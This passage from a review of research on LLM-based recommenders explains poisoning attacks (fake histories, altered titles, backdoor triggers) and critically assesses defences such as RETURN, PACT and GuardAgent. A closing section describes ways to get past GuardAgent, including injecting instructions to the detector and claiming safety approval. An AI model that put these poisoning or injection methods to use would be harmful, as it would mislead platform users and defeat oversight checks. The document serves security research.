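$$\text{BehSim}(c\mid s)=\cos\left(\mathbf{e}_{[s;c]},\,\mathbf{e}_{avg}\right),$$

where $\mathbf{e}_{[s;c]}$ is the text embedding of the history with $c$ at the end, and $\mathbf{e}_{avg}$ is the average embedding of real histories. The program repeats this until the fake history is as long as the average real one.

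The rule should produce ordinary-looking histories, but it doesn't favour the target, which is just one of the candidates. A history could reach its full length without including the target. Zhao and colleagues nonetheless write that the histories encode a strong preference for it. Either the description leaves out a step, or some fake users may not help promote the target.

The attacker first retrains the surrogate with the fake histories to check whether the target ranks higher. She then enters the same histories through her fake accounts and waits for the platform to retrain.

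### Twenty-four extra customers

PUDA was used to promote the same five unpopular items per dataset as the 2024 title edits. For each dataset, the table compares it with the best of four combinations, each pairing random fake histories with an edited title from one of the 2024 attacks. All percentages are exposure rates in top-50 lists.

| Data | Fake accounts | No attack | Best 2024 attack with random histories | PUDA | Real users reached (no attack → PUDA) |
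|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | 805 | 0.032% | 0.045% | 0.093% | 13 → 37 |
| Goodreads | 121 | 0% | 0.056% | 0.066% | 0 → 4 |
| Steam | 598 | 0.084% | 0.147% | 0.164% | 25 → 49 |

The numbers of accounts and users are calculated from the size of each dataset. On beauty products, 805 fake accounts added about 24 real users. Across the datasets, each extra user took between 25 and 33 fake accounts, so a seller would spend less by giving those users the product for free.

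PUDA's relative gains are much more impressive, but they started from an extremely low base. It nearly tripled the top-50 exposure of beauty products and raised their top-10 exposure by a factor of 3.9, from about four users to 16. An average beauty product appears on 0.092% of top-50 lists and an average game on 0.156%, so if these rates are per item, PUDA made obscure products about as visible as typical ones. On Goodreads, where the average book reaches 1.2% of users, the targets were still almost never recommended.

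With so few users, small differences between methods mean little. PuncAttack without fake histories matched PUDA's 0.066% on Goodreads, which is about four people in each case. The results for beauty products also contain a small error, because PUDA's NDCG@10 is slightly higher than its hit ratio. That isn't possible when each hit adds 1 to the total for the hit ratio and at most 1 to the total for NDCG.

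Zhao and colleagues also combined the titles from TextFooler and DeepWordBug with different fake histories. On all three datasets, PUDA's histories led to more exposure than random histories or a bandwagon attack. Exposure rose steadily as the share of fake accounts grew from 0.5% to 2%. It was above zero even without fake accounts. On Goodreads, this must be due to the new titles, since the unedited books had no exposure. The published ablations don't compare the histories alone with the full attack, so it's unclear how much the histories contribute on their own.

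The results also don't include the number of queries, although the threat model allows only a limited number. If the attacker sees the histories of a fifth of the beauty customers and makes one altered copy of each, she needs about 8,000 queries. With one copy for each of the three kinds of change, she needs about 24,000. A shop normally bases its recommendations on an account's own history, so for each query she would have to click through about nine items in the right order. Unless she can clear and reuse accounts, building the surrogate would take at least ten times as many accounts as the attack itself.

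### Fake histories when nobody can edit the text

A platform could prevent the first half of PUDA by freezing its item text. In *AlignPoison*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested what an attacker could still do. The recommender they attacked represents each item by three codes, which together form its semantic identifier. A program converts the item's text, along with the images and sound for short videos, into a vector and then into the codes. Qwen2.5, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, reads a history as a series of these codes and generates the codes of the next item. The seller's words reach the model only through the codes, and the attacker can't change the codes, the text or the prompt.

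AlignPoison has a narrower goal than PUDA. It promotes a target to users whose most recent item is a particular popular product, the trigger. In one example from the industrial supplies data, the trigger is a digital caliper and the target is a metal hose clamp. A customer had looked at cutting oil, an angle gauge and the caliper. The clamp was missing from the clean model's first 50 recommendations, but the poisoned model ranked it first.

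A fake history consists of a short prefix $Q$, the trigger $I_p$ and the target $T$, in that order. Even random prefixes worked. When 1% of the training histories were fake, the share of triggered users with the target in their top ten recommendations rose by 43.3 percentage points for industrial supplies, 33.5 for office products and 9.8 for videos. Similar fake histories without the trigger raised it by 0.1, 0.0 and 1.3 points, so nearly all the effect came from putting a popular item directly before the target. Every test history ended with the trigger, so it's unclear whether the attack would also work when the trigger appears earlier.

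The full method looks for better prefixes. A fake history should be most useful if it resembles situations that real customers get into, which requires a prefix that is common and that often leads to the trigger. The attacker can't observe either directly, so she submits short histories and studies the recommendations. She estimates how common an item is from how often the platform recommends it. If the trigger ranks high after prefix $Q$, she assumes that $Q$ often leads to it. The two signals combine into

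$$U(Q)=\phi\big(r(Q)\big)^{w_r}\cdot \widehat{\text{pop}}(Q)^{w_p},$$

where $r(Q)$ is the trigger's rank, $\phi$ is a function that falls as the rank gets worse, $\widehat{\text{pop}}(Q)$ is the estimated popularity of the prefix's items, and the exponents set the weights. The program drops any prefix after which the trigger doesn't appear on the list. It then draws prefixes with probabilities proportional to $\exp(U(Q)/\alpha)$.

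The default value of $\alpha$ is 0.5. If two prefixes have scores of 0.8 and 0.3, the first gets 73% of the fake histories and the second 27%. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, the first would get over 99%. In the tests, concentrating the histories this much weakened the attack, and so did spreading them more evenly than the default does.

The table shows the percentage-point increase for the top ten. The older attacks are three ways of choosing fake histories, which Zhang and colleagues adapted by adding the trigger and the target to the end of each history.

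| Data | Fake histories | Random prefix | Best older attack | AlignPoison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial supplies | 0.5% | 19.9 | 22.7 | 36.7 |
| Industrial supplies | 1% | 43.3 | 43.9 | 52.4 |
| Office products | 0.5% | 15.0 | 11.5 | 21.5 |
| Office products | 1% | 33.5 | 11.9 | 33.9 |
| Videos | 0.5% | 11.3 | 9.3 | 23.2 |
| Videos | 1% | 9.8 | 6.9 | 23.0 |

Better prefixes clearly helped on videos and industrial supplies. On office products, they helped only with the smaller number of fake histories. At 1%, random prefixes did slightly better in the top three and the top five.

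Some of the results are strange. For office products, doubling the number of fake histories cut the effect of a bandwagon-style prefix from 11.5 points to 5.0. Adding fake histories should not weaken the attack, so random variation in training may account for several points in either direction. The published settings list only one random seed.

Neither signal helped much alone. On office products with 0.5% fake histories, prefixes chosen only for popularity raised top-three exposure by 4.8 points, compared with 10.0 for random prefixes. Choosing prefixes only by the trigger's rank raised it by 11.2 points, and using both signals raised it by 16.6.

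The method needs few queries. On videos, 100 queries produced a gain of 22.5 points, almost as much as an unlimited search, and 20 queries produced 18.4. The prefixes contain at most two items, so a new account could set up a query with two clicks. This is much more realistic than submitting thousands of full-length histories, as PUDA does.

The headline figures apply only to customers whose latest item is the trigger. The most popular trigger in the industrial data makes up roughly 6% of the training interactions. If 6% of histories end with it, an increase of 52 percentage points would put the target on about 3% of all top-ten lists. Each video trigger accounts for about 1% of interactions, so the overall gain is between 0.2% and 0.3%, which is still large for an item that starts with at most five interactions.

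Zhang and colleagues stress that conditional promotion leaves other recommendations largely intact. This holds for the two product datasets, but on the video dataset, the top-ten hit ratio for users without a trigger fell from 0.06 to 0.04 with 0.5% fake histories, a drop of about a third based on these rounded figures. They concede that their measure doesn't show whether the target stays hidden from users without the trigger.

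### Changing text and images together

Some recommenders also use product photos. Guan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *VENOMREC*, argue that photos protect these systems against altered text, because the unchanged photo still shows what the product is. Their attack changes the text and photo together. It computes the average text-and-image vector of bestsellers in the target product's category, then alternates between small edits to words and to image regions, bringing the target closer to this average. The attacker supplies the altered content through a group of compromised accounts and adds the target to their histories.

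The attacker never queries the victim but must know which public models it uses to process text and images. The main victim was VIP5, a version of P5 that takes images, and the attacker controlled 0.1% of the accounts in each of three Amazon datasets, or 19 to 39 accounts. The target item appeared in an average of 73% of top-20 lists. On the clothing dataset, a version of the attack that only changed the histories reached 27%. Image edits raised this to 42% and separate text edits to 56%, while coordinating the two raised it to 72%. Since uncoordinated edits already doubled the exposure, the photo can't be much of a safeguard.

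The experiment probably makes the attack look stronger than it would be in practice, for two reasons. Before the attack, VIP5 had the right item in its top 20 for 34% of clothing customers. That would be remarkable if it had ranked all 23,033 items in the catalogue, so the test probably used a short list of candidates, as some of P5's tests did. The method also alters the numerical features that a vision model extracts from a photo. A real attacker would have to upload a photo that produces those features, which may be harder.

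### What each attack requires

| Attack | What the attacker edits | What the attacker sees | Share of fake data or accounts | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRec | Titles and fake histories | Nothing of the model in the outsider's version; an insider may see everything | 1% of examples (about 6% for TALLRec) | The trigger also works on new items |
| PUDA | The target's title and fake histories | A fifth of interactions, and recommendation lists | 2% of users | Only the chosen targets gain |
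| AlignPoison | Fake histories only | The catalogue, and recommendation lists | 0.5% to 1% of histories | Targets gain after their trigger item |
| VENOMREC | Text, images and histories | Bestseller lists, and the names of the public models | 0.1% of users | Only the chosen targets gain |

All four attacks take effect only after the platform retrains. The attacker can't correct a mistake until the next training run, and the platform has time to delete her accounts. But she doesn't need the output probabilities or the prompt. PUDA and AlignPoison show that recommendation lists alone can guide an attack, although both assume that she can get a list for almost any history she chooses.

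The attacks can't be ranked by their success rates, because the experiments differed in how much they favored the target. BadRec's target was always among the candidates, and AlignPoison counted only users whose latest item was the right one. PUDA had neither advantage, and it reached one in 600 users on the games data and at most about one in a thousand on the other data.

It is also unclear how these attacks would scale. On a platform with 100 million customers, 2% is two million fake accounts, which few sellers could run. But the number of fake histories may matter more than their share. One percent of the industrial supplies data is at most about 370 fake histories, and if a few hundred were also enough on a far larger platform, the attack would take little effort. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Souly and colleagues, whose title includes the claim that poisoning large language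 models takes a "near-constant number" of samples. None of the four experiments tests this for recommenders. A test would need to keep the number of fake histories fixed while increasing the number of real ones.

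## Detecting and resisting altered text and histories

A platform can correct text and clean histories before they reach the model, scan its catalogue for altered listings, or train a model that depends less on wording. Researchers have tried all of these since 2024, but mostly against existing attacks, which test how well a defence works when the attacker doesn't know about it. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows the defence and looks for changes that still work against it. Adaptive tests are much harder to pass because the attacker can often avoid whatever the defence detects.

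### Correcting titles with GPT-3.5

Zhang and colleagues also tested a simple defence in their 2024 paper on title edits. They asked GPT-3.5-turbo to correct possible errors in grammar, spelling and word substitution in each altered title, then gave the corrected version to RecFormer. The table shows exposure rates for beauty products; the rate with the original titles was 0.00458.

| Attack | Exposure under attack | Exposure after correction | Share of the gain removed |
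|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 0.02134 | 0.00587 | 92% |
| PuncAttack | 0.01654 | 0.00601 | 88% |
| TextFooler | 0.02844 | 0.02012 | 35% |
| BERT-Attack | 0.02705 | 0.02043 | 29% |

GPT-3.5's corrections worked well against misspellings and stray punctuation, but poorly against substituted words. On sports goods, they removed only 3% of TextFooler's gain. This is expected because "ePople" is an obvious mistake, while "Healthy Hair Nourishment" contains no error to find. A platform could compare each title with a saved earlier version, but there is no earlier version if a seller uses the altered title in a new listing from the start.

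The defence barely changed the quality of recommendations. With DeepWordBug's titles corrected, NDCG@10 was 0.01251, compared with 0.01258 before the attack. However, Zhang and colleagues describe correcting adversarial titles, and a real platform doesn't know which titles are adversarial. It would have to correct the whole catalogue, including unusual brand names that GPT-3.5 might mistake for errors. If the experiment corrected only the altered tenth of the catalogue, it gives little evidence of how correcting the rest would affect recommendations.

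An attacker could easily adapt by running each candidate title through GPT-3.5 during her search and keeping only the edits that survive. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this, but most of TextFooler's edits already survive, even though it doesn't select them for that. The researchers also tested the defence only against attacks that promote an item.

### Cleaning a history with other people's histories

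In *Retrieval-Augmented Purifier for Robust LLM-Empowered Recommendation*, Ning, Fan and Li (2025) tackled the untargeted attack instead. Their defence, RETURN, looks for items that don't belong in a user's history and removes or replaces them before the platform fills in the prompt. It doesn't change the recommender's parameters, so the platform can add it to an existing system.

RETURN first goes through a large set of other people's histories, which in the experiments is the training data. It counts how often each pair of items appears a given number of places apart. If $C^{\epsilon}_{ij}$ is this count for items $i$ and $j$ at a distance of $\epsilon$ places, the score of item $i$ in the user's history is

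$$A_i=\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{C^{|i-j|}_{ij}}{\sum_{z} C^{|i-j|}_{iz}}.$$

As an example with invented counts, suppose a customer's history lists a tent, a stove, a necktie and a lantern, in that order. Other customers' histories contain 200 items directly beside a tent, and 30 of them are stoves, so the stove adds 30/200, or 0.15, to the tent's score. Neckties never appear two places from a tent, so the necktie adds nothing. The lantern, three places away, adds 0.05, which brings the tent's score to 0.20. The necktie scores only 0.01 because its usual neighbours are shirts and belts, so it is the most suspicious item.

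The program then draws a number $n$, usually three or four, and deletes or replaces the $n$ items with the lowest scores. It deletes an item if its score is exactly zero, meaning that the item has never appeared at the relevant distance from any of the others. It replaces the rest with items that fit the history better, so it might replace the necktie with a sleeping bag. It doesn't delete them all because a short history gives the recommender little information.

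The defender does not know how many items an attacker has inserted, so RETURN repeats the cleaning ten times with different values of $n$. The recommender produces a list for each cleaned history, and a vote among the ten lists decides the final recommendations.

Ning and colleagues compared RETURN with seven other defences, several of them borrowed from chatbot security. The attack was a version of CheatAgent that inserts three items into the history and leaves the template unchanged. The table gives H@5 for P5 with sequential item numbers.

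| Defence | What it does | MovieLens | LastFM | Taobao |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 0.212 | 0.040 | 0.142 |
| Attack without a defence | – | 0.065 | 0.014 | 0.086 |
| Retokenising | Splits the prompt into different tokens | 0.009 | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| Example histories | Adds the histories of five other users | 0.055 | 0.017 | 0.056 |
| Safety instruction | Tells the model to filter out noise in the history | 0.062 | 0.012 | 0.087 |
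| Paraphrasing | Has a language model reword the prompt | 0.063 | 0.018 | 0.081 |
| Random deletion | Deletes three items at random | 0.097 | 0.022 | 0.089 |
| Random deletion with a vote | Combines the results of ten randomly shortened histories | 0.092 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| Perplexity filter | Deletes the three items with the highest perplexity | 0.130 | 0.018 | 0.094 |
| RETURN | Deletes or replaces items that don't fit | 0.138 | 0.027 | 0.112 |

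Most of the chatbot defences failed because the prompt consists largely of item numbers. A language model that rewords the prompt has no information about item_4045. Retokenising breaks the number into pieces that P5 hasn't learned, and this did far more damage than the attack. The safety instruction works only if P5 follows plain English, which it hardly does, as the added "not" in the earlier CheatAgent tests showed.

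RETURN recovered about half of the lost accuracy on each dataset. On MovieLens, it did only slightly better than the perplexity filter: about 836 users got the right film in their top five, compared with 787 for the filter. RETURN's lead was much larger when the films had random numbers. Its H@5 was 0.093, close to the 0.106 without an attack, while the filter's was 0.063.

These results also isolate the effect of inserted items, which the original CheatAgent experiments combined with inserted words. Inserting items alone reduced H@5 by 69% on MovieLens and 66% on LastFM, almost as much as the mixed attack. On Taobao, it reduced H@5 by 39%, compared with 31% for the mixed attack. Keeping the prompt template secret therefore gives a platform little protection against an attacker who can insert items into a user's history.

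On LastFM, CheatAgent cut the number of correct top-five lists from 44 to 15, and another attack, which has a language model generate the inserted items, cut it to seven. RETURN raised these numbers to 29 and 27, respectively.

### What RETURN costs everyone else

RETURN treats three or four items in nearly every history, tampered with or not. If no items have been inserted, it removes genuine ones. On unaltered MovieLens histories, it reduced H@5 from 0.212 to 0.168, a loss of about a fifth. With random item numbers, the loss was 11% on MovieLens and 25% on Taobao. The reported loss for Taobao with sequential numbers is 29%, but that row repeats the results of a different experiment and may be a copying error. Ning and colleagues nevertheless write that RETURN "has little impact" on users whose histories are intact.

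RETURN is worth running for every user only if many of them are under attack. On MovieLens with sequential numbers, it raises H@5 by 0.074 for attacked users and lowers it by 0.044 for everyone else, so it improves the average only if more than 37% of users are under attack. With random numbers, the threshold is 18%. Real attacks are surely much rarer, so a platform should probably apply RETURN only to accounts it already suspects someone has tampered with.

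The paper also reports that 87% of recommended items stayed the same for unaffected users. That figure seems to come from pooling the items recommended to everyone, so it doesn't show whether each person still received the recommendations that suited them.

Ning and colleagues tested one to five insertions on LastFM. RETURN helped in every case, but less as the number of insertions grew. With five, it recovered about a third of the lost accuracy. The number of items it treats is centred on 3.5, close to the three insertions used in the main tests. An attacker who knew this could insert more.

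The attacker could also choose items that RETURN would leave unchanged. CheatAgent selects items for the damage they do and ignores how often they appear with the rest of the history. An adapted version would consider only candidates with high scores $A_i$. These items may do less damage because they are closer to the user's real interests, but nobody has measured how much less.

An attacker can also use fake accounts to get past RETURN, because each term in $A_i$ is a share of item $i$'s own neighbours. Suppose an obscure item has only five recorded neighbours at some distance, and all five are entries for the same bestseller, planted by the attacker. In the history of anyone who bought the bestseller, the obscure item would get a term of 1, far higher than any term for the tent. Ning and colleagues altered up to 30% of the items in the reference histories and found no loss of protection,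 but nothing suggests that they chose the changes to help particular items pass.

RETURN is the only defence described here that researchers tested against an untargeted attack. In principle, it might also remove an item that an attacker inserted to promote something to a single user. It can't help against an altered title, because it only counts items and doesn't use their text.

### Scanning for poisoned titles and accounts

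RETURN protects a model that the platform has already trained. Its experiments leave out poisoning on the grounds that frequently retraining a large model is infeasible. Yet in the same year, the same three researchers published BadRec, an attack that teaches the model to recommend any item whose title contains a trigger. BadRec works only if the platform trains on the altered data.

P-Scanner, a defence against BadRec, is a language model fine-tuned to recognise titles that contain a trigger. The platform can't know which trigger an attacker will use, so a separate augmentation agent generates a varied set of poisoned titles as training examples, according to Wang and colleagues' survey of trustworthy recommendation. P-Scanner then checks the catalogue and flags poisoned items so that the platform can keep them out of the recommendations.

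Ning and colleagues report that P-Scanner greatly reduced BadRec's success on TALLRec as well as on their main victim model. When they used a general-purpose language model as the detector without fine-tuning, it flagged so many unpoisoned titles that recommendations became much worse when the catalogue contained no poisoned items. A version fine-tuned without the varied triggers did better. Fine-tuning seems to help mainly by teaching the detector what ordinary titles in the catalogue look like, since product titles are full of odd strings that a general model could easily mistake for a trigger.

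An attacker might avoid P-Scanner by choosing a less conspicuous trigger. Yang and colleagues argue that such detectors mainly find unnatural strings, such as the ending of "Hat_5v", and leave fluent promotional text largely unexplored. A common word such as "classic" would be very hard to flag because thousands of legitimate titles contain it. But it would also be a worse trigger, because those titles would weaken the rule during training and any rival whose title already had the word would benefit.

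A text scanner can't detect AlignPoison because its trigger is a popular product that customers really buy, so a platform would have to look for the fake histories. The survey by Wang and colleagues describes LoRec, which uses a language model to estimate how likely each user is to be a fraud and gives suspicious users less weight in training. LoRec might catch random click histories, but AlignPoison's fake histories can consist of a few plausible purchases followed by the target, and the survey doesn't report a test of LoRec on them.

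The survey also covers RewriteDetection, which splits an item's text into two parts and has a language model judge whether a language model has maliciously altered the remaining content. This seems to match the rewriting attacks of 2025 more closely than P-Scanner does. But many honest sellers now use chatbots to polish their descriptions, so the fact that a language model rewrote a text is weak evidence of manipulation.

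### Training a recommender to ignore a rewrite

In PACT, Chen and colleagues train the news recommender to give a headline and its rewrites the same score, so that rewriting a headline doesn't raise its score. PACT doesn't try to find altered headlines.

They first collect rewrites of each article's headline from 16 sources. Twelve are prompts that ask for things like the style of CNN or the *National Enquirer*, a neutral or sensational tone, or extra suspense. The other four are two versions each of LANCE and ATR-2FT, built on different language models. A screening step discards rewrites that change the facts.

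Each time an article comes up in training, the program picks one of its rewrites at random. It computes

$$d=\left(\frac{f_\theta(h,\tilde x)-f_\theta(h,x)}{\tau}\right)^2,$$

where $f_\theta(h,x)$ is the score of the original headline $x$ for a reader with history $h$, $\tilde x$ is the rewrite, and $\tau$ is a fixed scale. If $\tau$ is 0.5 and the rewrite raises the score from 1.2 to 1.6, then $d$ is 0.64. If it raises the score only to 1.3, $d$ is 0.04. Training minimises

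$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{rec}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{con},$$

in which $\mathcal{L}_{con}$ averages $d$ over clicked and unclicked articles, with equal weight for each group, and $\lambda$ is 0.3. A model could make $\mathcal{L}_{con}$ zero by giving every article the same score. The recommendation loss $\mathcal{L}_{rec}$ prevents this by rewarding the model for scoring the article a reader clicked above up to four that the reader saw and ignored.

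PACT starts with an ordinary trained recommender and trains it for two more passes through the data. It uses a single rewrite each time, so the extra training work doesn't grow with the number of rewrites, and training still covers a range of them over repeated visits to the data. The platform runs no extra checks afterward, so readers get their recommendations as quickly as before.

Chen and colleagues simultaneously replaced 300 headlines from the MIND news data, 100 from each of three levels of popularity, in a catalogue of 42,416 articles. The attackers used Gemma models, which played no part in training the defence. The table shows the results for LANCE, the attack with the strongest effect on average rank. Each cell gives the percentage of cases, across all readers and targets, in which an article ranked higher with its new headline, followed by the average number of places gained.

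| Defence | NAML | NRMS | LSTUR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% / 1,444 | 61.4% / 2,275 | 56.6% / 959 |
| Best other defence | 54.8% / 632 | 58.4% / 1,693 | 54.9% / 534 |
| PACT | 52.6% / 205 | 55.4% / 1,271 | 53.3% / 50 |
| PACT, with LANCE retrained against it | 52.5% / 213 | 55.2% / 1,249 | 53.2% / 47 |

The percentages make PACT's effect look smaller than it is. A rewrite with no systematic effect would still move articles up about half the time, so only the excess over 50% suggests successful promotion. PACT removed between half and two thirds of this excess. It also reduced the average number of target articles in a reader's top 50, for instance from 0.134 to 0.095 on NAML. PACT was weakest on NRMS, where LANCE still gained more than half as many places as it had without a defence.

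The other defences in the comparison also train on rewrites. Source Bias was designed to stop recommenders favouring text from language models, and SheepDog to make fake-news detectors less sensitive to style. PACT's advantage over them seems to come mostly from its wider range of rewrites. When Chen and colleagues used PACT's loss with rewrites from only one prompt, the results were much worse. Four sources based on LANCE and ATR-2FT were more useful than all twelve prompts, so training on rewrites optimised for ranking apparently helps in a way that stylistic variety doesn't.

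Some of this protection carried over to attacks PACT had not been trained on. When LANCE was removed from the training sources, LANCE attacks gained 94 more places on NAML, 83 more on NRMS and 78 more on LSTUR than they did against full PACT. Their total gains were still smaller than against either of the other defences.

### Retraining the attacker

The last row of the table comes from an adaptive test, in which the researchers trained a new LANCE rewriter on new feedback from each defended recommender. They did the same for ATR-2FT, which also uses the recommender's internal representations. Neither attack recovered much of its effectiveness. ATR-2FT's average gain on NAML was 258 places, compared with 1,215 without a defence, and on LSTUR its targets fell by 73 places.

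Testing with a retrained LANCE gives better evidence than reusing the old attack. LANCE had originally worked much better on NAML when trained on it directly, which was a reason to expect retraining to help here too. The tiny change suggests that PACT left little for this method to exploit on NAML and LSTUR. PACT left plenty to exploit on NRMS, but the first version of LANCE had already exploited it.

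Still, the attacker had to keep the same method and budget and could submit only one rewrite per headline, while a publisher could test twenty and keep the best. The instructions for the attacks also required preserving the headline's meaning, and PACT was trained only on rewrites that had passed a factual check. An attacker who doesn't care about accuracy may therefore still get a higher score with a false headline. The 16 sources also didn't include TextSimu's method of copying the language of popular items.

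PACT had little effect on accuracy. NDCG@10 fell by 0.3% on NAML and 0.8% on NRMS, and rose by 0.5% on LSTUR. The largest fall in any measure was 1.3%, for NDCG@5 on NRMS. Chen and colleagues claim that accuracy on unaltered news stays "virtually intact", but these figures come from data that includes the headlines LANCE changed. LANCE changed only 300 of 42,416 headlines, so the results for unaltered data are probably similar.

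PACT's penalty would also reduce the gain from honestly replacing a dull headline with a clear one, a drawback that accuracy on past clicks doesn't measure. The tests cover only rewrites that raise an article's score. The penalty might also limit rewrites that lower it, but PACT has no mechanism for handling false items in a reader's history.

### A detector that rewrites its own rules

GuardAgent, the detector by Yang and colleagues, checks whether someone has altered a title or description to promote the item. It stores what it has learned as written rules and examples, without changing any model's parameters.

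A language model writes the first rules, which cover things like odd spelling, exaggerated claims and false urgency. GPT-3.5-turbo then receives pairs of titles, one original and one altered, and uses the rules to pick the altered one. After GPT-3.5-turbo makes three mistakes, GPT-5 compares the titles in those pairs and revises the rules. It might narrow a rule that flagged ordinary marketing language, or add a sign of tampering that the rules didn't cover. Revising after a single mistake reduced the share of altered Amazon titles that GuardAgent caught from 88% to 67%, probably because one mistake is too little evidence for a general rule.

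GPT-5 checks each new title using the current rules and the three most similar labelled titles from memory. It answers yes or no and gives its reasons, which a human reviewer can read.

Yang and colleagues tested GuardAgent on the six text attacks from 2024, using musical instruments from Amazon and businesses from Yelp. They kept only alterations that had promoted the item, and used equal numbers of original and altered titles. In the table, recall is the share of altered titles that a detector flagged, and false alarms are the share of original titles that it flagged.

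| Detector | Amazon: recall | Amazon: false alarms | Yelp: recall | Yelp: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity threshold | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Language model alone | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| With fixed rules | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| With random examples | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.02 |
| With similar examples | 0.79 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.04 |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
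| GuardAgent | 0.88 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.01 |

The perplexity detector was almost useless because its threshold was set to flag fewer than 1% of original titles, and real product titles are often so strange that a few typos don't stand out.

On Yelp, GuardAgent's recall was only three points higher than that of a language model given three similar examples, and its main advantage was fewer false alarms. It was weakest on substituted words, especially in business names, which vary so much that an odd word looks normal. The GPT-3.5 correction of 2024 had the same weakness.

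In this study, the language model alone rarely raised false alarms but missed most attacks. In the P-Scanner experiments, which used different models and attacks, an untuned model flagged far too many genuine titles. A platform would be wise to measure both false alarms and missed attacks on its own catalogue before relying on a general-purpose model.

### One altered listing in a thousand

Half of the titles in GuardAgent's test were altered. On the Amazon data, 97% of its alarms were therefore correct, but this figure would be far lower in a shop where almost every listing is honest. If a fraction $\pi$ of listings is altered, $r$ is the recall and $q$ is the false alarm rate, the share of correct alarms is

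$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)q}.$$

Suppose a shop has a million listings and sellers have altered one in 1,000. The published rates imply these results:

| | Altered listings | Honest listings |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Flagged at the Amazon rates | 880 | 29,970 |
| Flagged at the Yelp rates | 680 | 9,990 |

At the Amazon rates, only about 3% of the alarms would be correct, so removing every flagged item would punish 34 honest sellers for each manipulator caught. At the Yelp rates, about 6% would be correct, but the detector would miss a third of the altered listings. Yang and colleagues recommend human review for important decisions. Reviewing the 30,850 alarms at one minute each would take over 500 hours.

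For half of the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 3% to about 0.09%. Scanning fewer listings might be easier. If the shop checked only items whose exposure had risen sharply after a title change, perhaps one in 20 would be altered, and 61% of the alarms would then be correct. This assumes that the detector's error rates stay the same for such items, which is uncertain.

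The false alarm rate in practice could also differ from the published one. The test uses items' original titles as its honest examples, and its altered examples include rewrites that merely add "top-notch" to a guitar listing. Many honest sellers write like that, so a shop would have to decide whether to flag them.

### Getting past GuardAgent

Yang and colleagues cite a second test as evidence that GuardAgent adapts to new threats. They let it learn from the six older attacks and then tested it on DrunkAgent, which hides instructions to the recommender in an item's description. GuardAgent detected every case, with hardly any false alarms.

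But DrunkAgent is easy to detect because its instructions look nothing like a normal product description. In the published example, GuardAgent's explanation lists the punctuation, the capitals and the claim that the product deserves the top ranking, all of which an attacker could remove or tone down. Although DrunkAgent was new to the detector, GuardAgent's designers already knew the attack, since Yang had led the work on it too. Most importantly, nobody had changed the attack to get past GuardAgent.

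An attacker could do this without access to the platform's rules. She could give a language model her own list of suspicious signs and discard every title the model flags. She could also submit several versions and see which the shop accepts. If each version had an independent 12% chance of escaping, as the Amazon recall implies, at least one of ten would get through 72% of the time. Versions of the same title probably share many features, so the true figure may be lower, but allowing unlimited attempts still makes the detector much less effective.

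GuardAgent may also be vulnerable to the kind of attack it is meant to catch. It puts the seller's text into a prompt and asks a language model for a verdict, so a seller could include instructions for the detector or claim that the platform's safety team has already approved the description. The DrunkAgent test doesn't measure this because its instructions only tell a recommender what to write in an item's memory.

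Like PACT and the GPT-3.5 correction, GuardAgent addresses only attacks that promote an item through its text. An attacker who adds three unsuitable films to a user's history leaves every title and description unchanged, so GuardAgent would have nothing to flag.
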